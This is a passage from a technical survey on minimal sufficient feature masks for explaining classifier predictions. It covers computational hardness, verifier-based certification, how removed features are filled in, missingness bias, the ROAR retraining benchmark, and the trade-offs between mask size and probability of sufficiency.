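| Baseline | NP-complete | An upper bound on the minimum, which one run of the model confirms |
| Robust | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | An upper bound only if somebody has proved that no allowed fill-in changes the label |
| Probabilistic | NP$^{\text{PP}}$-hard | An upper bound subject to sampling error, unless somebody computes the probability exactly |

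NP contains the yes/no problems for which we can quickly check a proposed solution. Here the question is whether a sufficient mask with at most $k$ features exists. Under a fixed baseline, we can check a proposed mask with one run of the model. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and every known algorithm for them takes exponential time in the worst case. So if a paper reports a mask with 70 pixels, we can easily confirm that the minimum is at most 70, but we may have no practical way to rule out a sufficient mask with 40.

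Robust sufficiency requires a mask that works for *every* allowed fill-in. Problems of the form "there is a mask such that for all fill-ins" are typical of $\Sigma_2^P$, a class widely believed to be harder than NP. Even checking a single mask is hard. If a mask has only withstood an adversarial attack, the true minimum could be larger than the reported size.

Checking exactly whether a mask is probabilistically sufficient means adding up the probabilities of all the fill-ins that preserve the label. The "PP" in the class name refers to this kind of counting. If we sample instead and the true probability is close to the required one, the same mask can pass with one set of samples and fail with another, which can lead to different mask sizes.

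Finding a mask close to the minimum size is also hard in general. Bassan, Eliav and Gur show that for baseline and probabilistic sufficiency, it is NP-hard to guarantee a mask within a factor $n^{1-\epsilon}$ of the smallest, for any $\epsilon > 0$. If the smallest mask is non-empty, keeping all $n$ features gives a mask at most $n$ times its size, so the best guarantee we can hope for is barely better than that. For robust sufficiency, the factor is $n^{1/2-\epsilon}$ and the problem is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard. With 784 pixels, $n^{1/2}$ is 28, but the theorem is about what happens as $n$ grows and sets no limit for any one image size.

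These are worst-case results, and as Bassan, Eliav and Gur say, they don't directly bound the running time of heuristics. A heuristic may well find the smallest mask for an ordinary photograph, but there is no way to know that it did. Their method trains the network to output small masks, which avoids the search but doesn't prove that the masks are minimal either.

The difficulty is also specific to explaining single predictions. Bassan, Huang and Katz consider one set of features for a whole dataset, and require the predicted label to stay the same with a given probability, averaged over the inputs. This averaged sufficiency is monotone. If the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, we can find a subset-minimal set in polynomial time, even for a neural network. Such a set could help someone decide which features to stop collecting, but it doesn't explain any individual prediction.

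### What verifiers can certify

A neural-network verifier is software that tries to prove that no input in a given region changes the label. If greedy deletion checks each removal with an exact verifier, the resulting mask is provably subset-minimal under robust sufficiency. This takes one verifier call per feature, and each call solves an NP-hard problem. Certifying that a mask is the smallest possible can take exponentially many calls, but some networks have a structure that avoids this.

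Bassan, Elboher and colleagues study neural additive models, which pass each feature through its own small network and add up the results:

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i).$$

The label is positive if the total is at least zero. For a positive prediction, let $d_i$ be the most that feature $i$ can lower the total when it varies within the allowed region. A mask is sufficient exactly when the $d_i$ of the dropped features add up to no more than $f(x)$. To drop as many features as possible, we drop those with the smallest $d_i$ first.

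Suppose $f(x) = 5$ and four features have $d$ values of 1, 1, 2 and 5. Greedy deletion that starts with the smallest values removes three features, using up 4 of the 5, and keeps one. If it starts with the last feature instead, it uses up the whole 5 and has to keep the other three. Both masks are subset-minimal, but the second is three times the size of the first.

In practice we can't compute the $d_i$ exactly. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues use a verifier to narrow down each one until they can order the features, then find the cut-off by binary search. They compared the results with greedy deletion in column order and in an order based on how sensitive the prediction is to each feature. The table gives the average number of features kept and the average time.

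| Dataset | Smallest mask | Greedy, column order | Greedy, sensitivity order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.00 (36 s) | 16.58 (635 s) | 16.27 (637 s) |
| CREDIT | 3.76 (133 s) | 12.42 (474 s) | 3.82 (408 s) |
| FICO HELOC | 5.59 (318 s) | 15.60 (146 s) | 9.45 (250 s) |

On Breast Cancer, the greedy masks are about four times larger than necessary, even though the greedy procedure is designed to return subset-minimal masks. Ordering the features well nearly eliminates this excess on CREDIT but barely reduces it on Breast Cancer. The exact method was the fastest on two datasets and the slowest on FICO HELOC, where sorting the features took more time than it saved.

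In the same paper, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues replaced the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced samples per check, and the average mask shrank from 3.76 to 2.67 features on CREDIT and from 5.59 to 3.04 on FICO HELOC. But only 31% and 25% of these masks, respectively, passed a later check by the verifier. A mask smaller than the certified minimum can't be sufficient, so much of the apparent gain in sparsity came from fill-ins that the samples missed.

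Additive models have this tractability, but they can't represent interactions between features. The classifier for the ten-word review is additive, because we can give "superb" two points and "funny" and "moving" one each, and require a total of two. The classifier for "superb, not bad" isn't, because "bad" helps or hurts depending on whether "not" is present. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) add components that take several features at once. They prove that finding the smallest mask becomes $\Sigma_2^P$-hard again, even when each component takes at most a fixed number of features.

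They recover tractability in two ways. One is to require that features interact only within small separate groups, so that each group can be treated as a single component. Under this restriction, the certified smallest masks were smaller on average than the greedy ones on each of nine tabular datasets. For German Credit, the average sparsity was 0.69, compared with 0.34 and 0.45 for the two greedy orders. Part of the gap may come from unfinished runs. Several of the average greedy runtimes are close to 3,600 seconds, which suggests a one-hour limit, and greedy deletion that stops early returns a mask that is sufficient but not yet minimal.

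The other way is to use a stricter definition, "strong sufficiency", under which two components that share a dropped feature may each use a different value for it. No real input can give one feature two values, so the definition rules out some masks that are sufficient. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, the smallest strongly sufficient masks had an average sparsity of 0.49, while greedy deletion in sensitivity order reached 0.60 under ordinary robust sufficiency. A provably smallest mask under one definition can therefore be larger than a greedy mask under another.

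For general networks, Boumazouza and colleagues use a similar sum as an approximation. Their tool, FAME, calculates linear bounds on how far each rival label's score could rise above the predicted label's score. If $b_i$ is the bound for rival $i$ with nothing dropped, and $c_{i,j}$ is the most that varying feature $j$ can add to it, then a whole set $A$ of features can safely go if

$$b_i + \sum_{j \in A} c_{i,j} \le 0 \quad \text{for every rival } i.$$

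The sum is essential because features that can each be dropped alone may not be droppable together. In the ten-word review, we can drop "superb" or "funny", but not both. After each batch, FAME recalculates the bounds for the remaining features, and at the end it tests the features still left one by one.

The resulting mask is minimal only relative to the bounds. If the bounds are loose, FAME keeps a feature because it can't prove that the feature is droppable. Boumazouza and colleagues therefore pass the mask to VERIX+, an earlier method that they run with an exact verifier. The table compares this combination with VERIX+ alone by the average number of pixels or other inputs kept and the average time on a laptop.

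| Network | VERIX+ alone | FAME, then VERIX+ |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 (14 s) | 224 (14 s) |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 (57 s) | 114 (34 s) |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 (56 s) | 333 (9 s) |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 (185 s) | 322 (138 s) |

These networks are tiny. The fully connected ones have two hidden layers of ten units each, and the convolutional ones have two layers with four feature maps each, followed by a layer of 20 units. The allowed changes are also small, at most 0.05 per pixel for digits and 0.01 for signs. Even so, the certified masks are large. The 224 pixels kept for the fully connected digit network give a sparsity of only 0.71. On the fully connected traffic-sign network, FAME's masks are larger than those of VERIX+ alone, although Boumazouza and colleagues say that FAME consistently produces smaller masks.

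The exact step changed little on the digit networks, reducing the average mask from 225.1 to 224.4 pixels for the fully connected one and from 122.1 to 113.5 for the convolutional one. It isn't available for larger networks. On a network with five convolutional and two linear layers, trained on 1,024-pixel colour photographs, exact methods consistently ran out of time or memory. FAME finished, but it dropped only 241 pixels on average, a sparsity of 0.24, and its main search stage took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre GPU. Boumazouza and colleagues say the remaining gap between FAME's masks and the true minimum comes mainly from loose bounds, so the low sparsity may be due more to the verifier than to the classifier.

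### One prediction, many minimal masks

In FAME's comparison on the fully connected digit network, both procedures are meant to end in subset-minimal masks, yet their average mask sizes differ by 56 pixels. Both can succeed, because a prediction usually has more than one subset-minimal mask, and these masks can differ in size.

Under robust sufficiency, we can describe all the subset-minimal masks exactly. Bassan, Huang and Katz call a set of features a *contrastive reason* if changing only those features can change the label. A mask is sufficient if and only if it keeps at least one feature from every contrastive reason, since otherwise all the features of some contrastive reason could vary. In the ten-word review, the smallest contrastive reasons are {superb, funny} and {superb, moving}, so the only two subset-minimal masks are the one that keeps "superb" and the one that keeps "funny"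 and "moving".

A single input can have many minimal masks. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive if it contains at least five words of praise, and a ten-word review consists entirely of praise. Any five words then form a minimal mask, so there are 252 such masks, all cardinality-minimal. With twenty words of praise and a threshold of ten, there are 184,756. Reporting one of these masks with its sparsity of 0.5 would be accurate, but a reader could easily conclude that the other half of the review didn't matter.

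Carter and colleagues deal with this by running SIS repeatedly, each time on the features that earlier runs haven't used, until the remaining features no longer produce the decision. This gave them three separate subsets for one beer review. On the film review, it finds both minimal masks. But masks found this way can't overlap, so the procedure can miss most of the alternatives. It would return only two of the 252 masks for the all-praise review. For Greg, the college applicant in Darwiche and Hirth's example, it would return only one of his two sufficient reasons, because both include the entrance exam.

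The exam is a *necessary feature* because the college would have rejected Greg if he hadn't passed, whatever else was on his application. Under robust sufficiency, the necessary features are exactly those that all sufficient masks share. If changing a feature alone can flip the label, every sufficient mask has to keep it. Otherwise, the mask that keeps everything except that feature is sufficient. The film review has no necessary words because the sufficient masks {superb} and {funny, moving} share no words.

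This gives a lower bound on mask size that takes only one check per feature. We test whether each feature is necessary and count those that are, since no sufficient mask can be smaller than that count. If the necessary features are sufficient together, they form the only subset-minimal mask, and $n + 1$ checks are enough to prove it. The argument fails without monotonicity. In "superb, not bad", deleting any one word changes the label, so all three words are necessary under deletion, yet {superb} is sufficient alone.

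## How does the treatment of removed features change the size of the mask?

A prediction has no smallest sufficient mask until we specify what replaces the dropped features. Suppose we restore each dropped word of the ten-word review independently with probability 1/2. As we saw earlier, {funny} then preserves the positive label with probability 0.75. The empty mask preserves it with probability 1 − 3/8 = 0.625, because the label is negative only when "superb" is missing (probability 1/2) and "funny" and "moving" are not both present (probability 3/4). If the required probability is 0.6, the empty mask suffices and the sparsity is 1. If we instead delete the dropped words, the empty review is classified as negative, so the mask must keep at least one word and the sparsity can't exceed 0.9.

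The gap can be wider on other inputs. The all-praise review has ten words of praise, and its classifier labels it positive if at least five of them are present. The table compares deleting the dropped words with letting each one appear half the time.

| Required probability | Fewest words kept, deletion | Fewest words kept, each dropped word present half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 5 | 3 |
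| 0.95 | 5 | 4 |
| 1.00 | 5 | 5 |

For the same classifier and review, the highest possible sparsity ranges from 0.5 to 1 depending on the fill-in for removed features. Trained networks are also sensitive to the fill-in. On handwritten digits, the same SIS masks have sufficiency rates of 98%, 91% and 46% under three fill-ins.

### What each fill-in tests

| Fill-in | What replaces a dropped feature | What it means for a mask to be sufficient |
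|---|---|---|
| Zeros or mean colour | One constant value | The label survives when the rest of the image is flat |
| Blur | A smoothed copy of the same area | The label survives without fine detail elsewhere |
| MASK token | A special token that stands for a missing word | The label survives when the other words are hidden but their positions are still marked |
| Deletion | Nothing, and the text closes up | The kept words, read as a shorter text, get the same label |
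| Random sampling | A value drawn without regard to the kept features | The label survives on most random backgrounds |
| Conditional sampling | A value that a generative model considers likely, given the kept features | The label survives in most realistic inputs that share the kept features |
| Worst-case values | The most damaging value allowed | The label survives every allowed change |

When removed features are replaced with a constant value, dropping features that already have that value changes nothing. If the replacement is black, a minimal mask for a white-on-black digit therefore includes none of the background, even though the dark gaps on the left of a 3 distinguish it from an 8. Random pixel values can fill those gaps, so under random sampling the mask may have to include them. Blurring, like a constant fill-in, can leave useful features in place, because it preserves large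 areas of colour. If a classifier recognises beaches by large areas of blue and yellow, a blurred photograph may keep its label with no pixels restored.

Conditional sampling produces the most realistic inputs, but it can credit features that the model ignores. For example, the review classifier ignores the word "lead". If 96% of the reviews containing "lead" also contained "superb", a good generative model would restore "superb" at least that often, and {lead} would be sufficient at a required probability of 0.95. The mask would then reflect both the classifier and the correlation between words in the data.

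### When the model has never seen a masked input

Most of these fill-ins produce out-of-distribution inputs (unlike those the model was trained on). A mask might then pass or fail because grey squares or missing words distort the model's output, rather than because of the features the mask keeps.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs treated the same way reached 63.53%. So most of the information the task needs was still in the remaining 10% of pixels, but the original network couldn't use it in that form.

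*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) found that blacking out pixels also skews a classifier's outputs towards particular unrelated classes. This "missingness bias" made LIME's explanations inconsistent and indistinguishable from random ones. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a classifier that correctly detects a tumour in a full brain scan but changes its answer to "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant areas and leave the tumour visible.

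A bias like this makes some masks larger and others smaller. If black patches push predictions towards "healthy", a tumour scan needs extra patches to counteract them, whereas a healthy scan may need none. Someone comparing the average sparsity of the two groups could wrongly conclude that the classifier needs less evidence to call a scan healthy, when the fill-in causes the difference.

*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* finds that models' probability estimates are systematically unreliable on inputs altered for explanation. A tolerance on the model's probability, such as "the score must stay above 0.9", may therefore not mean the same thing on a masked input as on an ordinary one.

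A sufficient mask is arguably still accurate, because the model does give the original label to the masked input, whatever the reason. Hase and colleagues accept this, and say there is no doubt about why a given model's confidence changes when someone replaces features in its input. They object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but on inputs unlike its training data, a model's output depends heavily on its random starting weights and its designers' choices. They call explanations that rely on such inputs "socially misaligned", because they convey something other than what people take them to convey.

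Their example is a language model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. Dropping the only word leaves a lone MASK token, which never appeared in that training, so the model's answer is largely due to chance. If the answer happens to be "positive", the empty mask suffices for every positive word. If another random seed makes it "negative", every positive word needs a mask of size one. The two models could classify every real word the same way and still need masks of different sizes.

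### Training on masked inputs

Hase and colleagues first compared five ways of removing words: deleting them; replacing them with the MASK token, a vector of zeros, or words sampled from a language model; and applying an "attention mask", which stops the rest of the network from using the removed words but leaves the other words' positions unchanged. They trained ten copies each of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two tasks. SNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, and SST-2 asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of each input and used the models' remaining accuracy to judge how unfamiliar the masked text was to them.

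The attention mask and the MASK token did the least damage. The better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.6 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model and task. For BERT on SST-2, zero vectors were up to 10.45 points worse than the MASK token. Sampling from a language model was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, which is surprising because it is meant to produce realistic text. Part of that gap may arise because sampling was so slow that Hase and colleagues used only one random mask per input, whereas they took a majority vote over ten for the other methods. Plausible replacement words can also change a sentence's meaning, so a different label may be correct.

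They address this by also training the model on masked inputs. Each training batch includes a second copy of every input, with the same label, in which only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words remain. On SNLI, this raised BERT's accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between fill-ins. Across six datasets, it lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by about 0.7 points.

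They then searched for the best masks for models with and without this training, using 500 test inputs per dataset. Besides SNLI and SST-2, the datasets were BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), MultiRC (reading comprehension), FEVER (fact-checking) and Evidence Inference (findings of medical trials). Their search starts from ten random masks, repeatedly swaps kept words for dropped ones, and accepts a swap only if it improves the score. Each search could run the model up to 1,000 times.

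The table shows how many percentage points the model's probability for its original label fell when it received only the selected words, averaged over masks that kept 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the text. A negative number means the probability rose.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | With masked inputs in training |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −1.65 | 14.16 |
| SST-2 | −0.91 | 2.68 |
| BoolQ | −1.17 | −3.52 |
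| FEVER | −2.04 | −3.66 |
| MultiRC | −10.17 | −9.77 |
| Evidence Inference | −20.76 | −20.33 |

On SNLI, the ordinary models seemed to need very little text. The test keeps between 2 and 12 words of a 24-word input, and the models were slightly more confident with those words than with the full input. When models had been trained on masked inputs, masks of the same size lowered their confidence by 14 points. Hase and colleagues fixed the sizes in advance, so they didn't measure how many words would restore that confidence, but some masks would presumably need more.

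They attribute such differences to how easily a search can find fragments that send an ordinary model's confidence to 0 or 1. Training on masked inputs had a much smaller effect on the other datasets, and on BoolQ and FEVER the masks did slightly better after it. This is possibly because the four datasets other than SNLI and SST-2 pair a document with a question or claim, which Hase and colleagues never removed. Those masked inputs may have looked more normal to the models from the start.

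The results were more consistent for the opposite test, which removes the selected words and keeps the rest. When the search chose masks for this test, removing the selected words lowered confidence more in the ordinary models than in the models trained on masked inputs, on all six datasets. On BoolQ, confidence fell by 73 points in the ordinary models and 48 points in the others.

A large mask can also result from a weak search. With the same budget, LIME did worse than trying random masks in nine of ten comparisons on the keep-only test. Training the model on masked inputs does not fully remove the mismatch, because the training masks are random while the test masks are carefully chosen. Hase and colleagues estimate that generating real explanations during training could multiply the number of model runs by up to 1,000. They also acknowledge that the random seed may still influence the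 results.

### Correcting the outputs

Sridhar and colleagues leave the model's weights alone and correct its outputs. They measure missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicts each label on masked and on ordinary inputs:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_j q_j \log\frac{q_j}{p_j},$$

where $p_j$ is the share of ordinary inputs that get label $j$ and $q_j$ the share of masked inputs that do. If a classifier calls 50% of full scans healthy but 90% of masked ones, the bias is about 0.37.

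The MCal method replaces the model's label scores $z$ for a masked input with $Wz + b$. It fits the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ so that the corrected scores favour the label the model gave to the full input. This fitting problem has no false optima, and fitting took at most five seconds in its developers' timing test. Suppose the model labels a full scan "tumour" but scores the masked scan 1.0 for "tumour" and 1.8 for "healthy". A correction that subtracts 1.5 from the "healthy" score restores the original label, so the mask becomes sufficient without keeping another patch.

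They tested MCal on eight medical datasets of images, exam questions and tables, using a vision transformer, the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the decision-tree method XGBoost. MCal often left less bias than retraining the model or changing its architecture. On the brain scans, the corrected model also kept more of its confidence than the uncorrected one when given only the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest. XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values made the bias worse on two datasets, so a model designed to accept missing values doesn't necessarily treat them neutrally.

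The comparison with retraining favours MCal somewhat, because Sridhar and colleagues fitted a separate correction for each share of features dropped. A single correction for all shares typically did worse than retraining. With separate corrections, a mask may also pass at one size and fail at the next because a different $W$ and $b$ apply.

A low bias is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the formula compares only overall label frequencies. If a classifier labelled half the full scans healthy and then swapped every label on the masked versions, the bias would be zero, although no mask would be sufficient. MCal is also fitted to reproduce the original label even when the mask has removed the evidence for it. Masks could therefore be smaller after calibration because MCal removed an artefact, or because it learned to predict the original label from weak cues.

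### Is it still the same model?

Training on masked inputs, or retraining after masking, produces a different model from the one being explained. The ROAR ("remove and retrain") benchmark by Hooker and colleagues is the clearest case. It uses an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked share with the mean colour, and trains new networks from scratch. The further accuracy falls, the better the method scores. On three image datasets, three popular methods, including plain gradients and integrated gradients, did no better than a random ranking.

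Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one that produced the attributions, but argue that if its accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. In a synthetic test with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, they deliberately ranked the other 12 first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made this ranking look good, but with retraining it didn't fall until the informative features were being removed.

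The argument is much weaker when accuracy doesn't drop. Suppose a sentiment classifier relies on "superb", and we delete that word from all the training reviews. A new classifier can learn to use "excellent" instead and be just as accurate. Hooker and colleagues recognise this problem with redundant features and recommend testing several removal levels. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR indicates the dataset's key features more than it measures a particular model.

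Even a drop in accuracy is less conclusive than Hooker and colleagues suggest. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) smoothed attribution maps with a filter that had no access to the model, so the smoothing couldn't add information about the model. It still improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. The shape of the removed area seems to be responsible. On photographs of birds, accuracy was 71% after removing a random half of the pixels and retraining, but 28% when the removed pixels formed one random rectangle of the same area. Both masks have the same sparsity, but scattered pixels leave behind neighbours that carry much the same information.

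Retraining is even less useful for judging whether a small mask is sufficient. Hooker and colleagues also tried keeping the top-ranked pixels and retraining, and all the attribution methods scored within a narrow range. A network retrained on a random 10% of pixels already reaches 63.53% accuracy, so a mask can score well even if its pixels are poorly chosen. The test shows whether some network could learn the task from those pixels, which is a much easier condition to meet than preserving an existing network's prediction.

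The objection is weaker against Hase and colleagues' remedy if the model trained on masked inputs is also the one people use. The explanation and the predictions then come from the same network, though its accuracy is slightly lower. If a separate evaluator is trained on random masks instead, its results may not apply to the model in use. MCal falls between the two. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, but the masks describe the corrected outputs, so they explain the deployed system only if that system also applies the correction.

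An auditor of someone else's model usually can't change how it was trained, but can measure mask size under several ways of filling in the removed features. If the mask for a brain scan needs 20 patches when the removed areas are black and 3 when they are blurred, its size depends on the fill method as well as the classifier.

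## How much sufficiency is lost as the mask gets smaller?

If each dropped word of the ten-word film review returns with probability 1/2, the mask {superb} preserves the positive label with certainty, and the empty mask preserves it with probability 0.625. Sufficiency falls at different rates for other classifiers. Suppose a stricter classifier ignores "superb" and labels the same review positive only if it contains both "funny" and "moving". The table gives the highest probability of preserving the label at each mask size. For comparison, it includes the all-praise review, which is labelled positive if at least five of its ten words of praise are present.

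| Words kept | Film review, original classifier | Film review, stricter classifier | All-praise review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the all-praise review, going from five words to four lowers the best probability by less than two percentage points, because the other words can make up for the missing one. The stricter classifier needs two words together, so going from two to one lowers it by 50 points. If a mask can keep *at most* the stated number of words, the best probability in every column can only stay the same or fall as the mask shrinks.

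### Three ways to choose a point on the curve

Write $P(S)$ for the probability that the mask $S$ preserves the label. We can look for the smallest mask that is sufficient enough,

$$\min_S |S| \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(S) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

or for the most sufficient mask of a given size,

$$\max_S P(S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |S| \le k,$$

or we can put a price $\lambda$ on density and maximise a weighted sum,

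$$\max_S \; P(S) - \lambda\,\frac{|S|}{n}.$$

For the all-praise review, $\delta = 0.05$ gives a mask of four words and $k = 3$ gives a probability of 0.94. The weighted sum fixes neither number in advance, which makes $\lambda$ hard to interpret. On the film review, {superb} scores $1 - 0.1\lambda$ and the empty mask scores 0.625, so the weighted sum selects {superb} until $\lambda$ exceeds 3.75 and the empty mask after that.

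With the stricter classifier, {funny, moving} scores $1 - 0.2\lambda$, {funny} scores $0.5 - 0.1\lambda$ and the empty mask scores 0.25. The switch again comes at $\lambda = 3.75$, but the mask now drops from two words to none. No value of $\lambda$ selects {funny}, although a limit of $k = 1$ would. A weighted sum cannot select a size where the curve lies below a straight line between a smaller size and a larger one. The curve for the all-praise review has no such dip, so the weighted sum can select every size from five words down to zero.

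The same $\lambda$ also gives different guarantees on different inputs. At $\lambda = 1$, the mask preserves the label with probability 1 for both film-review classifiers, but with probability only 0.86 for the all-praise review.

The form of the penalty affects which masks are reachable. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* penalises the square of the average mask value. If we square the density in the example with the stricter classifier, {funny} does become the optimal mask for $\lambda$ between about 16.7 and 25. The paper also notes that rewarding only sufficiency and sparsity finds just the smallest set of indicative features, so it adds a term that rewards a low score for the dropped features on their own. For the film review under the original classifier, this term would favour keeping "superb" together with "funny" or "moving", because the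 dropped words would still be classified as positive if they included both "funny" and "moving". The sparsity would fall from 0.9 to 0.8.

### Fixing the area of an image mask

In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) object to the weighted sum that Fong and Vedaldi used in 2017. The sum combines the model's response, the mask's area and the mask's smoothness, which have no common unit. Different weights give different masks, and there is no clear way to compare them.

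Their alternative fixes the share $a$ of the image to keep and searches for the smooth mask $m_a$ of that area with the highest score for the label, blurring everything else. They then repeat the search for several areas and report the smallest one that reaches a required score $\Phi_0$:

$$a^* = \min\{a : \Phi(m_a \otimes x) \ge \Phi_0\},$$

where $m_a \otimes x$ is the image with the dropped pixels blurred and $\Phi$ is the model's score. In their experiments $\Phi_0$ is the score of the whole image.

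Gradient descent needs masks with intermediate values, so Fong and colleagues use a penalty to hold the area fixed. They sort the mask's values and penalise their squared distance from a list of zeros followed by the right number of ones. With four pixels and $a = 0.5$, the target list is (0, 0, 1, 1). A mask that is 0.5 everywhere has the right total but a squared distance of 1, while a mask with two zeros and two ones has a distance of 0. The penalty therefore both enforces the area and pushes the mask towards binary values. It still has a weight, but they make this so large that its exact value hardly matters.

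On a photograph of a porcupine, the best 15% of the image scored higher than the whole image. The rest of the picture presumably contained evidence for other labels or against this one. So if we measure sufficiency by the raw score, it can rise before it falls as the mask shrinks.

Fong and colleagues call $m_{a^*}$ "extremal" because no smaller mask reaches the required score. This is true by definition if every search finds the best mask of its area, but gradient descent doesn't guarantee that. Their standard settings also try only six areas (5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%), so a result of 20% doesn't rule out that 12% would have been enough. The claim covers only smooth masks, so isolated pixels could still reach the score with a much smaller area.

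### Rate-distortion explanations

Engineers who compress a photograph accept some error in exchange for a smaller file, and rate-distortion theory describes how small the file can be for a given error. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, treat the kept features as a compressed description of the input. The error is the change in the classifier's output when random values replace the other features. If $y$ is the input with those random values, the expected distortion of a mask is

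$$D(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Phi(x) - \Phi(y)\big)^2\right],$$

and the rate function is the size of the smallest mask within a given limit:

$$R(\epsilon) = \min\{|S| : D(S) \le \epsilon\}.$$

For a yes/no classifier, the squared difference is 1 when the label changes and 0 otherwise, so $D(S)$ is half the probability that the label changes. A distortion limit of $\epsilon$ is then the same as probabilistic sufficiency with $\delta = 2\epsilon$. For the film review and the original classifier, the empty mask has a distortion of $0.375/2 = 0.1875$, so $R(\epsilon)$ is 1 when $\epsilon$ is below 0.1875 and 0 when it is 0.1875 or more. This is the curve from the first table with its axes swapped.

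With graded outputs, distortion differs from the other measures in two ways. It counts a rise in the score as an error. If the whole image scores 0.7 and the masked image always scores 0.9, Fong and colleagues would accept the mask, but its distortion is 0.02. Distortion also penalises variation, because it splits into two parts:

$$D(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Phi(x) - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(y)]\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}[\Phi(y)].$$

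If the masked image scores 0.4 half the time and 1.0 the other half, its average score is 0.7, the same as the whole image's score, but the distortion is 0.045.

Because finding the smallest set is intractable in general, Macdonald and colleagues replace the binary mask with scores $s_i$ between 0 and 1 and minimise $D(s) + \lambda\|s\|_1$. Their definition minimises the size of the mask under a constraint on distortion, whereas this algorithm minimises a weighted sum of distortion and size. To estimate the distortion without sampling, they treat the activations in each layer as normally distributed and pass their means and variances through the network. On two image datasets, they report better results than established methods, particularly for sparse explanations. *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) later states the same framework in a third form, with the size of the mask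 fixed in advance.

### The price of certainty

Wang and colleagues measured, on a small scale, how much smaller a mask can get if we give up certainty. They used census data with 11 features per person, few enough to find the smallest logically sufficient mask by brute force. They then searched for the most sufficient mask of each size, starting from the empty mask, adding one feature at a time and keeping the few best candidates at each size. They filled in the dropped features by sampling from a model of the data, given the kept features.

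| Features kept | Average probability of preserving the label |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.99 |
| 4.3 on average | 1 (guaranteed) |

Reaching certainty requires 39% of the features on average, a sparsity of 0.61. Keeping only two features, a sparsity of 0.82, gives an average probability of 0.95. The curve has the same shape as for the all-praise review, with each extra feature adding less than the one before.

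The comparison makes the smaller masks look a little better than they are, because 0.95 is an average across people, whereas a guarantee applies to each person. The standard deviation across people is 0.08, so the probability must be below 0.95 for some of them. Wang and colleagues expect the gap in size to widen with more features or more complex models. That is plausible, but even here they had to remove three features from the census data to make the exact search feasible.

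On handwritten 3s and 5s, ten of the 784 pixels preserved the label with an estimated probability of 0.99. This is partly due to the fill-in, since a good model of digits can reconstruct much of a 3 from a few well-chosen pixels. The fill-in also explains why masks from Anchors, which has a target probability of at least 0.95, reached only 0.66 when Wang and colleagues drew the other pixels from their own model. Masks of the same size from Wang and colleagues' search reached 0.86.

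That search doesn't maximise the probability of keeping the label directly. It maximises the model's average output $E$ over the fill-ins, which is much easier to compute, and Wang and colleagues prove that this also guarantees a minimum for the probability:

$$P > \frac{E - T}{U - T}.$$

Here $T$ is the output at which the label becomes positive, and $U$ is the highest output possible with the kept features fixed. If $T = 0.5$, $U = 1$ and the average output is 0.9, the label stays positive in more than 80% of cases. The share can be barely above 80%, because outputs of 1 in just over 80% of cases and just under 0.5 in the rest average about 0.9.

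### Training a network to need fewer features

The methods so far explain a network that is already trained. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, by Bassan and colleagues, introduces sufficient subset training (SST), in which the network learns to produce small sufficient masks while it learns the task. The same hidden layers produce both the label and the feature scores, which are thresholded at 0.5 to give the mask.

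During training, the network processes each input twice, first whole and then masked. The training loss has three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}}.$$

$L_{\text{pred}}$ penalises wrong predictions on the whole input. $L_{\text{faith}}$ penalises the network when its prediction for the masked input differs from its prediction for the whole input. $L_{\text{card}}$ is the sum of the feature scores. In the second pass, the removed features are replaced with a fixed baseline, random values, or the most damaging values that a ten-step adversarial attack can find. This choice determines which form of sufficiency the network learns.

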